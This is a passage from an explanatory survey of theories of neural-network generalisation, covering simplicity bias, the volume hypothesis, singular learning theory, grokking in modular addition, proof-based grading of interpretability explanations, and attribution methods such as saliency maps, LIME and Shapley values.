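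Noise is not essential either. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with all 50,000 pictures in every batch. It classified 95.68% of held-out pictures correctly, about the same as with well-tuned small batches. That run still used randomly altered copies of the pictures, but accuracy stayed above 95% when those were also removed and the gradients had no randomness left.

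To get there, the team had to train for more steps, limit the size of each step and add an explicit penalty. The penalty came from earlier mathematical work on gradient descent. Because real steps have a finite size, gradient descent with learning rate η behaves approximately as if it were minimising

loss + (η/4) × (sum of the squared slopes)

With small batches, the extra term applies to each batch separately, so it favours weights at which the loss gradient is small for every batch. Full-batch training with the default settings had produced sharp minima and poor accuracy, but adding such a term by hand largely replaced the noise. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that deep learning works because of randomness, but it leaves open whether training needs the kind of regularisation that noise usually provides.

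### Simple functions take up more room

Another group, including Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and Ard Louis, attributes the bias to the architecture. They argue that a network with randomly chosen weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one.

Even a single unit shows the effect. Suppose it outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where each input is 0 or 1 and each of the three parameters is −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, twelve always output 0, four always output 1, and the other eleven each produce a different function, such as "both inputs are on". Random parameters therefore give a constant function 16 times in 27, whereas picking at random from all 16 possible functions of two inputs would do so one time in eight.

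For larger networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. Mingard and colleagues then weakened this preference for functions with short descriptions by changing the distribution of the starting weights, and generalisation got worse. This is good evidence that the preference helps cause generalisation. However, Damien Teney and colleagues found that the preference of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

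If networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, then weights drawn at random until they fit the training data should generalise about as well as weights found by gradient descent. Experiments on this "volume hypothesis" seemed to conflict. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that networks drawn in this way generalised worse than trained ones, while Entao Yang and colleagues, using estimates of volume, found that typical networks that fit the data perfectly often generalised as well as trained ones or better.

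Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first team had used at most 32 training examples and the second far more. They studied training sets of sizes in between, using small networks in which each weight was either −1 or 1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, far too many for random guessing to find a perfect fit to hundreds of examples. They instead used a method from statistical physics, and some runs took almost four weeks. The method walks at random through the possible weight settings and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited. They worked out how common each combination is from how strongly the method had to avoid it to even out the visits.

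| Training digits | Typical perfect fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

These are test accuracies for the smallest network on MNIST, where guessing would score 10%. With 600 training examples, a typical network that fits them all gets three quarters of new digits right, even though it was selected only for fitting those examples. Gradient descent still improves accuracy substantially. Its advantage shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, but for a deeper network on the same digits it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. Nobody knows whether the advantage would disappear for large networks with ordinary weights and millions of examples.

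Typical fits may even have advantages that test accuracy does not measure. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on an arithmetic task after also memorising noisy new data. Networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, dropped to about 75%.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a more exact account of volume. The volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, and the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, w can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

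In a classical statistical model, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights don't change the function the network computes. Watanabe proved that for a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weight settings according to how well they explain the data, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/n once the number of training examples, n, is large. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the excess would be 10 for the classical value of λ and 0.01 for a λ of 500.

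The theory applies to models with redundant parameters, for which the standard results of statistics fail. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian averaging, and for large networks researchers can only estimate λ near the weights that training produced. λ also depends on the data. It is small when the network can reproduce the true pattern with weights that can change in many ways with little effect on its output, and no theorem guarantees that photographs or English sentences have such a pattern.

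### Whether simplicity explains anything

Sterkenburg and colleagues, who object to compression bounds on similar grounds, think this missing guarantee affects nearly all the explanations above. In each, as they see it, researchers find that training prefers certain functions, such as those with a small norm or a short description. The researchers call these functions simple, then conclude that training generalises because, by Occam's razor, simpler functions are better.

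According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the classical theory supports only a version of Occam's razor that favours small classes of functions, however complicated the functions in them are. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 random labellings of all possible pictures before seeing any data. Each is as complicated as a function can be, but there are only 1,000 of them, so with 10,000 examples we can be 95% confident that every labelling's training error is within 2.3 percentage points of its expected error. The philosophers know of no comparable theorem that starts from the simplicity of a single function. Without one, they argue, appealing to "simplicity" makes an assumption about the world seem justified by a familiar principle.

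The linear example with 100,000 weak directions supports them. The smallest-norm fit is equally "simple" whether the signal lies in the strong directions or the weak ones, but it generalises only when the signal lies in the strong ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to suppose that the world is simple. This is a sweeping metaphysical claim, and the success of machine learning can't be both the evidence for it and the thing it explains. Another is to credit people, who collect, sort and label data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. This is more plausible for a curated set of photographs than for text scraped from the internet. A third is to look for the relevant structure one field at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward do this for images, whose statistics follow particular power laws that they believe deep networks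 are well suited to exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this last approach something of a retreat, because it gives up on a general principle.

The classical theory also needs an assumption about the world, as the philosophers acknowledge. Training error and expected error can be close together while both are high. To explain why a network gets 86% of new pictures right, a classical theorist would have to add that the small class of functions contains one that suits the pictures. The new explanations need their assumption even to explain why the gap between the two errors is small. This makes them less general, but that may be worth accepting if researchers can state the assumption precisely and check it, because the explanations would then still have content.

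Theorists have begun to state the conditions under which solutions that fit the training data generalise. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves guarantees for smallest-norm fits in linear regression, under conditions on how the data vary that resemble those of Bartlett and colleagues. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) goes further, studying a learner with no preference for simplicity, which picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings of a large ReLU network that fit the data. The paper proves that if some much smaller network can reproduce the true pattern, the random choice will probably generalise.

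The reason is again volume. One can place the small network inside the large one and set the connections that lead into it from the remaining units close to zero. The remaining units then cannot disturb the result, so most of their weights are free to take any value. If the large network has width W and depth D and the small one has width w and depth d, the error is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

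ignoring constants and logarithms. For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 and a small one of width 10 and depth 3, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about ten million parameters.

This answers part of the philosophers' complaint. Nobody has to assume that the learner is biased towards simple functions, because the theorem derives that bias from the architecture. The theorem still depends on an assumption about the world, that a small network can reproduce the pattern, but this assumption is now explicit. The theorem is weaker for noisy data. If a fixed share of the training labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that share multiplied by the width W, so at a width of 1,000 the bound is vacuous unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Nobody can run this learner on a large network, so the theorem does not establish what gradient descent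 does.

### What the newest theories predict

A theory of generalisation is more credible if it predicts something its authors did not build into it. Pakman and colleagues' account does modestly well by this standard, because it implies that gradient descent's advantage should keep shrinking as datasets grow, which others can check.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) proposes a geometric mechanism based on how far one can move in a straight line from a training picture, through the space of possible pictures, before the network's answer changes. During training these distances grow, mostly in directions to which the network is insensitive, and new pictures tend to fall within these distances of training pictures of the same class. To test whether this growth causes generalisation, the researchers added a term to the loss that lengthened or shortened the distances. On MNIST, test accuracy was 87.4%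 with ordinary training, 89.0% with longer distances and 75.2% with shorter ones.

The second of these changes is a weak test. The researchers shortened the distances by training the network to misclassify slightly altered pictures, and almost any theory would predict that this harms accuracy. The mechanism also fits too many outcomes. Pictures that the network gets wrong usually lie within reach of training pictures too, but those training pictures belong to the wrong class. Some coverage appears even after training on random labels, though much less (17% to 24%, compared with more than 80% on standard data). The theory describes how a network extends its answers from old pictures to new ones, but it does not explain why those answers are usually correct.

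Litman and Guo offer a more testable explanation. They let the tangent kernel change during training and divide the possible errors on the training set into two groups. Training reduces errors in the first group, the signal channel, but leaves those in the second, the reservoir, unchanged. They prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on predictions for new data. Within the signal channel, a pattern that many examples share pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. The random part of each batch's push partly cancels out across steps, so its effect grows only as √T.

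For a squared loss, they also prove that the changes in a network's outputs on the training data exactly determine the changes in its outputs on test data. In their experiment, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991, even though the kernel had changed substantially. But applying the formula requires the kernel at every moment of a completed training run, so it cannot be used to predict the result of a new one. The reservoir also does not explain harmless interpolation, because a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no error left to store there.

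The theory's best support comes from a training rule that Litman and Guo derived from it. The rule updates a weight only if

(average slope)² > (variance of the slopes) / (batch size − 1)

where the slopes come from the separate examples in a batch. If four examples give slopes of 2, 1, 3 and 2, the left side is 4 and the right side about 0.17, so the weight changes. If they give 5, −4, 3 and −2, the left side is 0.25 and the right side about 4.4, and the weight stays where it is. On a task in modular division, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps with this rule and 29,450 without it. The rule also helped when the researchers fine-tuned a language model on human preferences after swapping 30% of them: its accuracy at telling the better reply from the worse rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

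These results are useful, and a theory that merely redescribed training would not have led to them, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Satrajit Chatterjee had already suggested in 2020 that networks generalise because gradient descent favours changes that help with many examples at once, which would also be a reason to ignore slopes that point in different directions.

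## A small network whose generalisation has been explained

The theories in the last two sections try to explain why networks generalise without looking at what any particular network computes. Researchers have studied the computation itself in one small network, a single-block transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. Researchers can now explain how it gets its answers and why the same method works for sums that were not in its training data.

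### Generalisation that arrives late

Networks of this kind attracted attention because they learn oddly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on parts of arithmetic tables and tested them on the missing entries. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. One network, trained on half of all divisions modulo 97, got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalising in the first 100,000. After close to a million steps, it got nearly all the other divisions right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

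The delay depends on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, removing 1% of the training data raised the typical waiting time by 40% to 50% when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

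Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and transformers. By controlling the size of the weights, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. The explanation for one transformer may therefore not apply to other models or tasks.

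### Addition on a circle

The network that adds modulo 113 comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 sums. It has around 227,000 parameters, more than enough to memorise these sums, and it initially did so.

The finished network adds much as one adds hours on a clock. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding a number means turning by an angle. It does this on several circles at once, and the circles differ in their frequency k, which is the number of times one goes round while counting from 0 to 113. With w = 2πk/113, the first weights turn each number a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and the feedforward layer then combine the coordinates of the two numbers, in effect using two identities from school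 trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the last weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each of its frequencies, the network computes a value for every possible answer, which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other. It adds up these values across all its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

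Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequencies 1 and 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first two identities turn these into (−0.22, 0.97), which is where 2 lies on the circle. The scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
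| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would lead its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.6. Extra frequencies matter even more modulo 113, where the network uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each frequency the right answer scores 1. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn of 113, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35.

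These formulas do not depend on which pairs were in the training set. They give the right answer the highest score for every a and b, so a network that follows them must generalise.

### Removing frequencies

Researchers can easily read a neat pattern into a network that does not rely on it. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing just ten directions from the hidden layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

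A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly follow a simple expression in a single frequency, and the other 79 fit less well. Replacing the 433 units with those expressions left accuracy unchanged.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. The "restricted" loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its outputs. The "excluded" loss is its loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from its outputs, which measures how well it performs by memorising alone.

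| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The jump in test accuracy is therefore the end of a gradual process. The network builds the circles while its behaviour on new sums hardly changes, and it gets those sums right only once the memorised answers fade. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which penalises large weights. The circles produce the same answers as memorisation with smaller weights, so once they have formed, the penalty removes the memorised answers. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regulariser. But Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, so something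 else must have had the same effect there.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a good test of this explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below a certain amount of data, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than generalising. Varma's team correctly predicted that a network which had grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it trained further on too little data, and that a network trained on an amount of data near the threshold would generalise only in part.

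*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the algorithm can be present even in networks that never generalise. The study examined networks that scored 0.40% after training on very noisy labels. The researchers read off the positions of the waves in the weights, and the idealised networks they built from these positions got 95.8% of sums right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. However, they supplied the form of the algorithm themselves, and the noisy networks could not use it.

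Researchers must know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can compute progress measures. The measures can therefore explain a jump after it happens, but they cannot predict when the next one will come.

It is also unsettled why training produces circles, so even for this network, people understand the computation better than they understand how the data produced it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to a finished model that chooses its answer by something like a vote among units with different waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises analyses that write the weights as waves from the outset, because they presuppose that waves are relevant. It tries instead to derive the waves from the training data and the largest terms of the gradient.

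### Same answers, different algorithm

A small change to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the method described above the Clock. It requires multiplying coordinates, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention so that it treated all tokens equally, the networks learned another method, which they called the Pizza.

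The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie on the line through the centre and 2, and both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero for opposite numbers.

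Using several circles avoids the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle left and 91.4% with three.

As Zhong and colleagues restored the attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks needing more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right, only 34% met a strict criterion for arranging the numbers in clear circles, compared with 6% of those with four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not analyse in detail. This is an extreme form of underspecification, because all these networks have perfect test scores.

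Both teams had checked what the ReLU layer does by running it on every input, but had not explained how it does it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the layer in Pizza networks approximates an integral. Each hidden unit contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). They also found that the Clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the scores of these supposed Pizza networks, while the Pizza formula explains 86%. The units contain weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which make up for the Pizza method's weakness with opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final predictions.

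*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates that are nearly tied. At frequency 14, for instance, the right answer is nearly tied with the one that is off by 8. Only the right answer is in every group. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from trained networks match this prediction.

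Whether this makes the two methods the same depends on how much detail one wants. The shared description explains why both kinds of network succeed, but of the two descriptions, only the factor for opposite numbers shows which sums a Pizza network will get wrong if it loses some of its circles. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why the simplest networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while those with an extra layer use only a handful.

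### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers can keep revising their account of such a small network, they need a way to grade explanations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using an explanation to prove that the network is accurate. A good explanation should yield a short proof and a strong guarantee of accuracy.

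They tried this on an easier task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They used 151 one-layer transformers that had attention but no feedforward layer. These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

The guarantee is a lower limit on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. A program calculates the limit from the weights, and a proof shows that it can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, much as a poor prior weakens a PAC-Bayes bound without invalidating it.

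| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The third also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

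The last two rows show how understanding can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose one part of a score is 10 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and another part is 0 for even numbers and 10 for odd ones. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Someone who knows that both parts depend on whether the number is even can add them first and guarantee 10. Gross and colleagues also found that networks whose attention followed the explanation more closely tended to get stronger guarantees from proofs of the same length, although the link was only moderate.

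A test on 10,000 random inputs would estimate the accuracy of these networks better than any of the short proofs, though without certainty. The proofs are more useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that they can be used to grade a mechanistic explanation from any source for accuracy and simplicity.

Small errors without any pattern make it hard to apply the method to larger networks. An explanation always leaves something out, and the resulting errors mostly cancel in the real network, but a proof can't assume that they do. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1, and the excess grows as errors pass from one part of the network to the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that produce the attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger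 than the true error, and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel.

Yip and colleagues ran into a milder form of the problem, as their guarantee for the ReLU layer allowed a relative error of 48% to 70% when the actual error was 3% to 5%. People also have to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, a second model that learns to rewrite the activations of many layers as combinations of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the resulting guarantees were informative for single feedforward layers but vacuous for the whole model.

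*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a more modest goal. Its algorithms find a part of an image network that provably agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs. This agreement does not establish that the network's answers are right.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that errors behave as they typically do, instead of assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this idea. It wants an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

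The average activation of a single ReLU unit is easy to calculate. Suppose the unit receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where both inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is normal with a standard deviation of 5, so the average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 random inputs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

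In later layers the activations depend on each other and are no longer exactly normal. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, deal with this by tracking cumulants from layer to layer. The first two kinds of cumulant are the means and covariances, and the rest measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. They proved that for wide enough networks of fixed depth, when high precision is required, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked for ReLU networks. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

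The advantage of estimating from the weights grew as the events in question became rarer. Testing is weakest on rare failures, whereas an estimate from the weights can be made before any failure occurs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to treat how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem of this kind. The plan would also require a precise mathematical definition of good behaviour, which is easy to give for addition but very hard for a chatbot.

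So far the main results concern untrained networks with random weights. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of an ARC post, reports preliminary progress on trained networks with two layers. ARC hopes that, more broadly, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that exploits the network's structure can do at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, calls this conjecture the "matching sampling principle". In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the whole agenda an ambitious bet.

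Success would not necessarily make networks less opaque to people, because the explanation would be input for an algorithm and no human would have to understand it.

This is still far off, even for the small networks in the AlgZoo collection. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough merely to match sampling on one with 432 parameters. Its standard for full understanding is higher still, and requires that the surprise left by an estimate, measured in bits, be no greater than the amount of optimisation used to select the network. The network that adds modulo 113 is about 500 times larger, but it repeats one operation at five frequencies, and that operation was already known from standard trigonometry.

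## Explaining single predictions after the fact

Nobody can explain a large network as fully as the network that adds modulo 113. But someone whose bank has turned down their loan application wants to know why the bank's network rejected them, and doesn't need a full account of how it works. Engineers have developed many methods that try to explain a single output of a trained network.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed. An unfaithful explanation can still be very plausible. Since nobody knows the correct explanation for a large network's prediction, researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly.

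### Slopes

A saliency map is computed from the slope of the network's output with respect to each input, with the weights held fixed, whereas training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For an image classifier, the map has one slope per pixel and shows steeper slopes as brighter pixels, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the output most.

Suppose the counting network from the first section receives the inputs 0.8 and 0.9. Its output is 1.7 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.3. Both hidden units are active, so the slope of the output with respect to each input is 1 − 2 = −1, and the saliency map is (−1, −1). The map is correct, but only for small changes to the inputs. If both inputs were 0.3, the slopes would be +1.

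Slopes can also vanish where an input matters. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The method of integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black picture. It averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

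score of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × (average slope in xᵢ along the line)

As the input goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several other variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. GradCAM takes slopes with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation replaces negative slopes with zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. All three need white-box access.

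### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the network's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a film review or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the network on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

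Suppose a model computes f = x1·x2, both inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Deleting neither, one or both inputs gives four possible copies, and the output is 1 only for the copy with nothing deleted. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting linear model gives each input a coefficient of 0.5. If each deletion divides a copy's weight by four, the coefficients rise to 0.8. Nothing in the function determines which weighting is right, so two careful analysts can report different explanations of the same output.

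Shapley values come from economics. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a network, one starts from a baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

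Here d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

For the function x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), changing the first input from 0 to 1 adds nothing, and then changing the other adds 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 0.5, and integrated gradients gives the same result. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, so the choice of baseline matters as much as LIME's choice of weighting.

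Twenty inputs form more than a million possible sets, so programs usually estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. The best-known program is SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 for automated decisions about people.

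Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least £20,000. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £12,000 falls £4,000 short and is refused. Another £4,000 of income would have changed the decision, and so would £2,000 less debt. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares income with debt, and the bank can choose which to mention. Either way, the applicant learns something true about the model without learning its formula.

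| Method | Access needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | parameters | Which tiny changes to this input would move the output most? |
| Integrated gradients | parameters | How does the change from the baseline divide among the inputs, along a straight line? |
| LIME | outputs | Which simple linear model imitates the network near this input? |
| Shapley values | outputs | How does the change from the baseline divide among the inputs, averaged over all orders? |
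| Counterfactual | outputs | Which small change would have led to a different answer? |

### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any saliency map that depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on several image classifiers. They randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next one down, and so on to the input, and drew new maps at each stage.

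Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM, stayed the same "regardless of model degradation" on every network and dataset in the study, so both methods failed. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, the ones that failed had done very well on other measures of quality.

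With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the map of a photograph after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores no longer meant anything, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because the method multiplies the slopes by the input. In images of handwritten digits, the black background pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are.

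Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, as in the random-label experiments. A network trained this way has not learned what makes a digit a zero, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a zero as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers warn that an analyst could also mistake such a network's integrated-gradients map for a legitimate one. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither the network nor its training data.

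*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, maps for very different networks may all trace that object. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this modified test. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

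This is a fair defence of using guided backpropagation to find the relevant object, but not much of a defence of using it to learn which features of that object the network used. Passing either version of the test also does not show that a map is faithful, because nobody has the correct maps to compare it with.

### What a list of scores leaves open

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the inputs don't interact in the network, each input gets the score it would have on its own. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that these properties severely limit what users can infer about how a model would respond to changed inputs. Without further assumptions, users cannot conclude that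 their inferences are better than random guessing.

A case with one input shows why. Compare two functions:

f(x) = x
g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness therefore requires the score of x = 1 to be 1 for both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g, so someone who knows just the score can only guess which way the output will move. Linearity extends the problem to many inputs, because a network can add up separate functions like these, one for each input.

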